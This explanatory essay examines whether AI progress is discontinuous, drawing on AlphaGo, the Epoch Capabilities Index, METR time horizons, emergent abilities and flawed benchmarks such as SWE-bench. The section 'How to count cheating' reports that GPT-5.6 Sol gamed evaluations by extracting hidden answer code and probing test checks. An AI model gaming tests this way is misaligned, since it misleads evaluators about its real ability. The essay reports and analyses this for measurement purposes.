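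They also measure progress against its inputs (computing power, data and research effort) rather than time. A system that uses a hundred times the usual computing power may be years ahead of the trend over time and still perform only as well as its inputs would predict.

### AlphaGo

The argument over AlphaGo, a program that Google DeepMind built to play the board game Go, centred on inputs. In October 2015 AlphaGo won all five formal games against Fan Hui, three times the European champion. Fan won two of their five informal games, which allowed less time per move. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one.

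The president of the British Go Association called the first result a "large, sudden jump in strength". Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, had told Wired that such a victory was about a decade away. People at DeepMind and elsewhere repeated that experts had expected a long wait.

In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, published on the eve of the match with Lee, Brundage (2016) thought this exaggerated the surprise. Nobody had surveyed the experts properly. A year earlier, Brundage had asked Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a form of poker, how long superhuman Go would take, and Bowling had said five years at most. In 2011, the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend in computer Go to predict superhuman play in four years, and he was off by only a year. Progress then slowed, but by late 2015 programs from Facebook and others were improving quickly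 using neural networks.

AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning. A search procedure used both to decide which lines of play to explore. DeepMind's own tests showed that the program was stronger with these networks than without them. Brundage's main point was that the tests also showed how much its strength depended on hardware.

Go players measure strength with Elo ratings, which predict results. Someone rated d points above an opponent should win with probability

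1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so a lead of 400 points means winning about 91% of games, and a lead of 800 about 99%. With the same algorithms, AlphaGo's rating ranged from around 2,200 on the smallest hardware DeepMind reported to well over 3,000 on the largest, which is the difference between an amateur and a professional. The largest version ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics chips, far more than any earlier Go program had used. A version with 48 processors and one graphics chip was only slightly better than Crazy Stone, and may have been no better than the newest rival.

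Suppose Go programs had been gaining 100 Elo points a year, and a new one appears a year after the last record with 700 points more. That is seven years of progress in one, a discontinuity of six years. If the program loses 500 of those points when it runs on the hardware its rivals use that year, the remaining 200 are two years of progress in one, a discontinuity of one year. The six-year figure is the right one for a professional who has to play against the program, but the one-year figure is a better guide to how much its designers had improved the method.

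Differences in effort also complicate the comparison. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on AlphaGo, including experts on computer Go, while one or two people at Facebook had built its rival. Go was therefore not yet the kind of crowded field in which Shah and colleagues expect smooth progress. Brundage pointed out that if DeepMind had started the project ten or twenty years later with the same algorithms, better hardware might have taken it from amateur to superhuman strength in one step. In a neglected area, the size of a jump can depend on how long it takes before someone invests heavily.

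But Brundage's comparison was incomplete, because nobody had run Crazy Stone on AlphaGo's hardware. Shah and colleagues note that some methods gain much more than others from extra computing power. If Crazy Stone would have improved little with 280 graphics chips, then AlphaGo's ability to use them was part of its advance. Brundage also suspected that AlphaGo owed some of its strength to DeepMind's large collection of human games. In 2017, however, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero became stronger than AlphaGo by learning only from games against itself, though it used a great deal of computing power. OpenAI estimated that it used 300,000 times as much as AlexNet, the image-recognition network that began the neural-network boom in 2012.

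AI Impacts has listed the question among its promising research projects. According to *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, the group considered Go ratings "adjusted for hardware" a particularly important case to check. So AlphaGo seems to have been well ahead of what small teams with ordinary hardware had been achieving, but it is unclear how far ahead it was otherwise.

The rating also describes average strength against ordinary opponents. Later Go programs that were stronger on average than any human still lost to certain unusual strategies. Some of these were simple enough for a good amateur to learn and would not have fooled a competent human player. The trend in Elo ratings did not reveal this weakness because opponents in rated games rarely used these strategies.

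### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines tests

Go has one obvious measure of success, but language models do many things, and a benchmark for them stops being useful once most models score nearly 100%, because the scores no longer separate them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, tries to get around this by combining many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Overview* counts 41 benchmarks in the index.

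The method comes from educational testing, where it allows examiners to compare students who sat different papers. In the formula given in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model with capability C should get the following score on a benchmark with difficulty D:

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope a determines how quickly scores rise as models improve.

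This method can compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose an old benchmark and a new one both have a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 50% on the old benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. Model B scores 88% on the old one, which puts it 20 points above A, and 50% on the new one, so the new benchmark's difficulty equals B's capability. Model C has taken only the new benchmark and scores 73%, which puts it 10 points above B and therefore 30 above A. In practice nobody knows the slopes or difficulties in advance, so Epoch estimates them together with the models' capabilities, choosing the values that best fit all the scores. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 to fix the scale, and leaves out any model with fewer than four informative scores.

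If a benchmark has a steep slope, steady progress can look like a jump to someone who follows only that benchmark. WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, have the same estimated difficulty, but ARC-AGI has a much steeper slope. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, while its ARC-AGI score should nearly triple, from 25% to 72%.

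The method's weak point is that it gives each model just one number. Ho, Denain and colleagues admit in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that capability can't really be reduced to this. Anthropic's Claude models tended to do better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images, while Google's Gemini models showed roughly the reverse. Still, for benchmarks with more than 40 recorded scores, the single number explained about 81% of the variation between models on average. Google DeepMind paid for this research and two of its staff are co-authors, but Epoch controls the index and has published the code.

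### GPT-6 Astra and the disappointment over GPT-5

Epoch's scale defines the score of GPT-5, released in August 2025, as 150. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra almost 13 months later, and Epoch's September 2026 page on Astra lists its score as 167. Whether that broke the trend depends on how fast the best score had been rising.

| Earlier trend | Points a year | Expected in September 2026 | Astra's lead |
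|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's estimate from April 2024 | 15 | 166 | 3 weeks |
| Epoch's estimate from September 2024 | 14 | 165 | 7 weeks |
| Straight line from GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 9.9 | 161 | nearly 8 months |

The third row follows AI Impacts' usual method of averaging between two data points, but it is the least suitable here because it mixes a slow period with a fast one. The leads in the first two rows are too small to mean much. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5, the record holder in June, a 90% interval of about three points on either side, and three points equal eleven weeks of progress at the recent rate. If Astra's score is about as uncertain, Astra could easily have been on trend or slightly behind.

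All of these leads fall far short of AI Impacts' ten-year minimum, and it is hard to imagine one that would reach it. At 14 points a year, ten years of progress is 140 points, almost six times the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. When a trend is this steep, systems can change greatly without a discontinuity.

GPT-5 scored 24 points higher than GPT-4, the last OpenAI model whose name had led people to expect as large an advance. Yet many users and commentators called GPT-5 a let-down, and some took it as a sign that progress was running out. Epoch's scores for some of the models OpenAI released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 show when the improvement happened.

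| Model | Release | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |

When GPT-5 was released, subscribers had already been using o3 for months, and GPT-5 was only three points better. Ho and colleagues suggest "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps" as a relatable unit of progress, and they put o1-mini about half a jump above GPT-4. About half of the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was therefore available almost a year before GPT-5 was released.

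The version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI offered in mid-2023 scores 113, about 13 points below GPT-4. That improvement was roughly half as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but it was easier to notice because most people moved directly from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

The critics were right that GPT-5 was no great leap over o3. Those who had expected a leap because of the name or OpenAI's promotion had reason to complain about the promotion. But it was a mistake to infer that progress was running out, because GPT-5 was on trend and GPT-5.5 Pro reached 161.7 the following April.

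The table also contains a better candidate for a broken trend, o1-mini. When it appeared in September 2024, it scored 6.6 points above the record of 130, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had set less than three months before. Epoch estimates a rate of 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length before answering. At that rate, the gain was equal to about 13 months of progress, so o1-mini was about ten months ahead of the trend. Using only the records from GPT-4 up to that summer, the earlier rate was closer to 3 points a year and the lead was about two years. The two-year figure is very rough, because GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points.

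Either way, this was probably a larger break than any in the index since. It caused much less public excitement than DeepSeek-R1 did four months later, even though R1 scored 139.7, three points below o1.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered so good at attacking software that it gave selected organisations access first, so they could repair their own systems. The programme, Project Glasswing, included up to $100 million in usage credits. The announcement caused widespread alarm and an argument over whether the model was exceptional.

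Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, wrote in May that Mythos Preview was near trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The same month, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that in its own cybersecurity tests, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded two earlier trends in the length of tasks that models can complete. The institute had estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised that to every 4.7 months.

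Marcus's claim is hard to check because Epoch's general table lists no score for Mythos Preview. Anthropic calculated one using its own version of the index, with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of Anthropic's documentation, explains that those scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for the model, which made its score more uncertain.

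Even so, Marcus and AISI could both be right, because they were describing different abilities. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. Even if they made up a tenth of it, a model seven months ahead in cybersecurity and on trend in everything else would be only about three weeks ahead overall.

GPT-5.5's general score of 158.7 in April 2026 was about a month behind a trend of 14 points a year starting from GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a separate index. On that index, GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of trend (90% interval of one to five months), and Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead (three to thirteen months).

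The general index is good evidence against the claim that Mythos Preview broke the trend in AI as a whole. But it should not have reassured people who run hospital computers, because the alarm was about hacking, and a model can become more useful to attackers without improving at unrelated skills such as geometry.

Some sceptics argued instead that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on cyber tests and its release had caused no catastrophe. Epoch attributed part of the apparent similarity to a mix-up. Some evaluators had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, while Glasswing's participants received a much stronger one. Several of the tests first used to compare the two models were also nearly saturated, so a large difference in ability could produce only a small difference in scores. Harder tests published later showed a clearer difference between the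 models.

Those tests mostly measure exploit development, the process of turning a known software weakness into a working attack. The evidence is weaker for the other half of Anthropic's claim, that the model was also much better at finding weaknesses. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing had paid for an enormous amount of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

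Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability in curl, heavily inspected software that other AI tools had already scanned, and raised four false alarms. Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploiting vulnerabilities, but that its advantage in finding them probably lay more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which vulnerabilities were serious. Much as with AlphaGo, the gain is hard to interpret because results and spending rose sharply together, and nobody had given the older systems the same resources.

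AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described Mythos Preview as a "step up" in an area that was already improving rapidly. AISI also said it was unclear whether the results marked the start of a faster trend. Two models released within weeks of each other are too few to distinguish a one-off gain from a lasting change in the rate of improvement.

### Time horizons and the choice of a starting date

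AISI's measure resembles a better-known one from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. To estimate it, METR times people on a range of software and research tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve relating the model's success to the time people needed. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon still fails half the time on tasks that take people two hours.

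Because horizons have grown roughly exponentially, researchers summarise the trend as a doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives several doubling times, depending on which models are included. Suppose the best model has a horizon of two hours, and a year later a new one reaches 14 hours.

| Trend starts in | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Expected horizon | The new model is |
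|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 7 hours | 6 months ahead |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 14 hours | on trend |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 34 hours | nearly 4 months behind |

The last column is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings between the expected and actual horizons. Without misreporting any measurements, someone can announce a breakthrough by starting the trend in 2019 or a slowdown by starting it in 2024. The horizons also vary with how METR scores the tasks.

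To choose among several kinds of curve, Epoch AI fitted each one to data from 2023 onward and checked how well it predicted results left out of the fit. On three of four measures, including Epoch's own index and METR's time horizons, two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models such as o1 and one for the rest. The reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

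People tend to use "leap" for both a discontinuity, which raises the trend line once, and an acceleration, which makes it steeper from then on. If progress accelerates without a discontinuity, the first system on the steeper line may look ordinary, and the difference becomes obvious only a year or two later.

The date of the acceleration is less certain. Epoch AI estimates that progress on its index sped up in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15, several months before the first reasoning model. But it warns that estimates for models from before 2023 are very uncertain. It found a smaller acceleration, of 40%, for METR's horizons in October 2024.

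Two measures that bend in the same year support each other only partly. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons. This is reassuring if both measures track real ability, but *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that people design new benchmarks with existing models in mind, so the measures may share the same distortions. If test designers and developers both shifted their focus to checkable problems in mathematics and code in 2024, both lines would bend upwards even if the pace of progress elsewhere had not changed.

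### What a trend line cannot show

The same essay also questions whether equal distances on the index mean equal amounts of improvement. On IQ tests, for comparison, the step from 85 to 100 may not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. Epoch AI treats its scale as linear, so going from 140 to 150 should in theory be as impressive as going from 100 to 110, but it notes that other things people care about may not rise in proportion. When Epoch launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. A steady gain of 15 points a year could therefore make the time horizon eight times as long each year, and an employer might find the change irrelevant in the first year but overwhelming by the third.

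A trend is also weak evidence of how long it will last. Ho and colleagues extended theirs to October 2028 and got a time horizon of about 17 working weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. They called the forecast naive because it ignores what has been driving the improvement. If progress depends on ever larger spending on computers, the trend could flatten when the money runs short, with no earlier sign of this in the scores.

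A system's position on the trend line also doesn't show whether its method was new. DeepSeek's V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024, and its R1 scored 139.7 less than a month later, a gain equal to nearly half a year of progress at the frontier. R1 doesn't appear on the chart of record scores because o1 had already scored higher, but researchers learned more from R1 than from o1 about how to train such a model.

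A company can also break a record by running known algorithms on far more hardware, as DeepMind partly did with AlphaGo. And a smooth trend line can hide a series of changes in method, if each new technique arrives about when the previous one stops producing gains. Someone with only the scores could not have worked out when developers switched from enlarging language models to training them to reason.

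## Test scores that exaggerate or hide a jump

Unreliable test scores make a trend line unreliable. Some scoring rules make steady improvement look like a sudden jump, and some tests stop registering improvement at all.

### Emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it could not have been predicted by extending the smaller models' scores. One example is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3's scores stayed close to zero while the amount of computation used in training grew by several factors of ten, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. LaMDA, a family of Google models, made a similar jump at 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer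 did no better than guessing, while some with 70 billion or more did much better.

If abilities appear in jumps, a model's failure is weak evidence about what a larger model will do. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Brown and colleagues, who built it, suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, which had the same basic design and 540 billion parameters, later beat chance, so the insiders seem to have blamed the method when the problem was the model's size.

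In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo proposed in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from how answers are scored. Suppose an answer has ten symbols, and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is p¹⁰. The same arithmetic explains why the expense-claims assistant suddenly became useful.

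| Chance of each symbol (p) | Whole answer right (p¹⁰) | Average number of wrong symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.6 | 0.6% | 4 |
| 0.7 | 3% | 3 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

Each row has about one fewer wrong symbol than the row above. Someone who counts wrong symbols sees steady progress, but someone who gives a point only for a perfect answer sees almost no change for three rows and then a leap.

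To connect this with model size, Schaeffer and colleagues assumed that a model's prediction error per symbol, E, falls smoothly as the number of parameters, N, grows:

E(N) = (N / c)^α, with α below zero

The chance of getting one symbol right is then e^(−E), and the chance of getting L symbols right is e^(−L·E). Because L multiplies the error, a longer answer needs a larger model before its score starts to rise sharply. The formula assumes that symbols are independent, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real symbols aren't, but it produces curves much like the published ones.

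Small tests make the leap look even sharper. On a test with 100 questions, a model with p = 0.5 has about a 91% chance of scoring zero. A model with p = 0.6 gives perfect answers six times as often but still has a 55% chance of scoring zero.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation by having GPT-3 and its tuned versions multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. The share of fully correct answers jumped as the models got larger. When the researchers instead counted the mistakes in the same answers, performance improved smoothly. A test with many more questions showed that even the smallest model did better than chance.

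They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests that was the source of many claimed emergent abilities. More than 92% of these abilities appeared under one of two scoring rules. One gives a point only for an exact match. The other gives a point if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability, so with two options, a shift from 49% to 51% changes the score from zero to one. These are also two of the most common ways to score a test, so the 92% is weaker evidence than it seems that the scoring rules create the jumps.

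In a more convincing experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues created a jump on purpose. They trained networks to classify handwritten characters, and accuracy improved smoothly with size. When they gave a point only if a network classified every character in a short series correctly, the ability seemed to appear suddenly as the networks got larger. This proves that a scoring rule can produce a jump, but not that scoring rules produced all the others.

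Schaeffer made a stronger claim to Stanford HAI, his university's AI institute, than in his paper. He told the institute that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". In the paper, he and his colleagues wrote that some previously claimed abilities appear to be mirages, but that they were not ruling out emergent abilities in language models.

### What scoring does not explain

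Many users need the whole answer to be correct. Suppose a company wants a program to copy ten-digit account numbers from scanned invoices into its payment system. A version that gets nine of the ten digits right on average sends most payments to the wrong place or nowhere. Raising per-digit accuracy from 90% to 99% removes less than one wrong digit per invoice, but it raises the share of usable account numbers from 35% to 90%. That jump in usefulness is real, and the company would be foolish to ignore it just because another measure rose smoothly.

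Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind accept this point, although they think large jumps in general ability are unlikely. They write that "we ultimately care about the nonlinear metric", meaning the one that jumps. They add that researchers may find the smooth measure only after the jump, when it is too late to forecast it. For some tasks, such as writing a program that passes its tests, there is no obvious smooth measure.

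The useful part of the dispute is whether anyone could have predicted the jump. An engineer who knew that p was 0.7 and rising by 0.1 with each model could have predicted the last rows of the table fairly well, but one who had only the perfect-answer scores of 0.1%, 0.6% and 3% would probably have been surprised.

There is also evidence that scoring doesn't fully explain the jumps. Wei and colleagues raised the scoring explanation themselves in 2022 but considered it incomplete, partly because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tests, where there is no long answer to get wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues replied with the 49%-to-51% shift. But on a test with thousands of questions, that shift can produce a sharp jump in the total only if many questions cross the threshold at about the same model size. Otherwise the total rises gradually.

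*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scores models at different stages of training on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam, using the probability they gave to the right answer, which can rise gradually. This score still stayed flat until the models' error in predicting text fell below a certain level, and then began to climb. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) uses a specially designed retrieval task that a transformer cannot solve at a given difficulty without a minimum number of layers, whatever the scoring rule. This is a good counterexample to the claim that all jumps are produced by the scoring rule, but an artificial task can't show how common real thresholds are in commercial models.

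Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, think that benchmark curves cannot settle whether a jump is real, and that researchers should look inside the network for a mechanism that explains the new ability. Most of the 137 abilities in Wei's catalogue have not been studied this way. The paper also describes how a smooth curve can hide a jump. When networks of the same size are trained from different random starting points, some may learn a task while others don't. If larger networks are more likely to learn it, the average score rises gradually with size, even though each network either has the ability or lacks it.

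In a 2025 safety paper, Shah and colleagues distinguish broad ability from performance on single tasks. For broad benchmarks, they cite research that predicted the scores of models trained with ten times as much compute, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. On single tasks, most reported jumps were no larger than 50 points. They found only a few jumps from chance to above 90%, including one by GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems. The two they describe each involved roughly ten times as much training compute, and the curve might have looked smoother with smaller increases in compute.

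This supports their view that general ability rarely leaps without warning. But an error of 20 points is large for anyone making plans, since the expense-claims assistant went from useless to useful with a gain of 23. Shah and colleagues also note that many academic studies of emergence vary model size but keep the harness fixed, so they would miss a jump that comes from a better way of using the model.

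The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly says, in its chapter on future capabilities, that specific abilities can emerge unpredictably while overall performance improves steadily, and that researchers disagree about how unpredictable these abilities are. In its example, models improved sharply at adding large numbers when people prompted them to work step by step. That improvement came from how people used the models, which can also change from one test to the next.

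### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games that come without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. In September 2026 ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra with two different harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for several settings of reasoning effort, including these:

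| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harnesses differ mainly in how much information Astra keeps between requests. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes Astra writes, while the Provider Adapter also keeps its private reasoning and uses a feature called compaction to condense the record of the game when it gets too long. Astra scored higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort.

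OpenAI had complained about the missing memory in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded a model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. In OpenAI's tests on the public games, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% when it kept its reasoning and used compaction. OpenAI benefits from a harness that suits its own models, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra are consistent with its complaint.

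Both of Astra's scores are valid. The 62.7% is useful for comparing Astra with other companies' models, because ARC Prize tests them all with the same minimal harness. The 99.9% is a better guide to what a customer could get on these games, since the customer can use the memory features too. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. It described Astra as a "noticeable step-function change", though not as artificial general intelligence.

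News stories mistakenly compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site had made the same mistake. The mixed comparison gives a gain of 92 points, while the gain within the Standard harness was 55 points.

That correction can go too far, as it does in TNW's headline. In OpenAI's July test, Sol had memory features much like the adapter's and still reached only 38.3%. The games were different, so the comparison with Astra's 99.9% is rough, but the harness clearly wasn't the only reason for Astra's high score. Astra was far better than Sol under either arrangement.

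A score of 99.9% also leaves almost no room for improvement, so this column of the leaderboard can't show how much better OpenAI's next model is.

### How to count cheating

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one task Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In others it hid code in its early submissions to find out what the tests would check.

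METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, but it also published the results of two other rules:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave the attempt out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | none given |

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take people about 20 hours. It solves two without cheating, cheats on five and fails three. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 40% if the testers leave those attempts out. Whether the estimated horizon is above or below 20 hours therefore depends on how the testers count cheating. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, so a few attempts can also change the estimate a lot.

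Each rule measures something different, and none measures it well. Counting cheating as failure treats Sol as unable to do tasks it might have solved honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Counting it as success gives Sol credit for work it didn't do, although finding the shortcut may itself have taken skill. Leaving the attempts out removes several of the long tasks, and METR can't assume that the remaining ones are typical.

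The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is about four and a half doublings, which is over a year of progress even at the fastest rate METR has estimated. Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, so Sol was either behind it or far ahead, depending on the scoring rule.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, based on other scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend. That is a sensible guess, but because it relies on the trend, it can't be evidence that Sol followed the trend. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

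### Faulty tests and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified was for some time the standard test of whether a model can repair real software. Its 500 problems come from public Python projects. For each problem, the model receives a description and the code as it was before a programmer fixed it. The model succeeds if its own fix passes a set of hidden tests.

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) suggests that the benchmark was reaching its limits, though an outsider could have concluded that the models were. OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems.

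Most of these faults push scores down. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct fix doesn't need. One test looked for a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. For example, one programmer had fixed three bugs at once, and the benchmark described only one of them but tested all three.

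The 59.4% applies only to problems that were difficult for o3, and amounts to about 82 of the 500. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and a model at 80.9% could gain only about three points. Better models would then get nearly the same score as worse ones.

Leaked answers push scores up. The projects are public, so their code, discussions and release notes can easily end up in training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description didn't clearly ask for, yet the model's written reasoning mentioned the setting and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the improvement of the previous six months. Some of the solutions may have been lucky guesses, and the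 audit doesn't show that leaks caused that improvement, but leaks could account for all of it.

OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models about the benchmark, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description for some problems. This makes comparisons between models unreliable too, because a model that has memorized the name "get_annotation" will pass where a model that programs better but has never seen the project will fail.

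OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Scores on its public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the problems are broken and withdraws the recommendation. If all the broken problems were impossible to pass, no model could have scored above about 70%, so some must be passable. One likely reason is that some tests check so little that an incomplete fix passes. Engineers who reviewed the benchmark found this fault in 9.4% of the problems.

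### Questions to ask about a reported jump

Suppose a company announces that its new model scores 50% on a test where its previous model scored 40%. If the test had 50 tasks, the new model got five more right, which could easily be luck. With 2,000 tasks, the same gain is very unlikely to be luck.

Did the two models have the same harness, number of attempts and budget? If the company also changed the harness, the most useful missing number is the old model's score in the new harness. How did the testers treat attempts that broke the rules, and how much would the result change if they treated them differently?

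If a test gives no credit for nearly correct answers, a score with partial credit would show whether the old model was already close. That score is the more useful one for predicting how the next model will do. For someone who wants to use the current model, the more useful score is whichever better reflects the job.

Could the model have seen the problems or answers before? The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that most developers do not track or disclose this, so a company's silence doesn't mean the model hadn't seen them. Has anyone checked a sample of the passes by hand, as well as the failures?

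Finally, faulty tests can keep even a perfect system from scoring 100%. If they limit a benchmark to 84%, a rise from 80% to 82% is half of the improvement it could still show.

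## Surveys and interviews of researchers and the public

Few people read a benchmark's scoring rules. Most get their opinion of AI from a colleague, a company's website or a newspaper, so it matters who sounds confident and whether their confidence is justified.

### Distance and certainty

*The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) describes how uncertainty about a technology varies with distance from the work of producing it. In MacKenzie's research on nuclear missile guidance, which led to the idea, engineers who estimated a missile's accuracy knew how many assumptions went into the figure. Officials who relied on the figure without having produced it were much surer of it. Opponents of the missile programme, and people committed to a rival weapon such as the bomber, also had doubts. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, the line is high at both ends and dips in the middle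 to form the certainty trough. MacKenzie calls it an oversimplification to expect that the people who build a technology trust it most and those who know nothing about it fear it.

The sociologist Harry Collins argues that "distance lends enchantment". In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* (2015), he says that science looks more "decisively perfect—or wrong" the further one is from the real work. Outsiders don't see how much judgement went into a result, so they can be more certain than insiders.

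Both ideas predict that the people who train an AI model will be less sure about it than the people who resell it. A researcher has watched the model fail after someone reworded a question, while a consultant who sells a product built on it has mostly seen it work and has to sound confident.

MacKenzie expects people far from a technology to doubt it, and Collins expects them to be certain. Both can be right, because MacKenzie means confidence in the technology and Collins means confidence in one's own opinion. A literary translator who is sure that no machine will ever translate poetry fits both descriptions. To test Collins's rule, a survey would therefore have to measure how sure people are of their opinions, as well as whether they trust AI.

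Lahsen, who observed and interviewed climate modellers, found the certainty trough too simple. Producers and users of knowledge were hard to tell apart, and the modellers were sometimes worse than some users at spotting their own models' shortcomings. The same complications arise with AI. A start-up that tunes another company's model is both a user and a producer, and a doctor who tries a chatbot on 50 of her own cases may learn things about its medical mistakes that its makers don't know.

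Both ideas also fit poorly with history. Dostert and Rosenblatt produced the knowledge in question and sounded surer than almost anyone. But they were talking to reporters and funders, and people don't always say what they privately think to such audiences. Anonymous surveys and interviews are one way to get closer to those private views.

### The AAAI survey

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading society of AI researchers, published a report on the future of the field. The report covers 17 topics (Smith, 2026, *AAAI presidential panel*). Rodney Brooks, whose law about overestimating machines came up earlier, chaired the chapter on hype.

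Brooks reports in *AI Perception vs. Reality* that 79% of those who answered disagreed that the current perception of AI's capabilities matches the reality of research and development. But only 36% of the survey's respondents chose to answer the questions on this theme, and Brooks warns that this self-selection must be kept in mind. The share of all respondents who disagree could be anywhere from 28%, if none of those who skipped the theme would disagree, to 92%, if all of them would.

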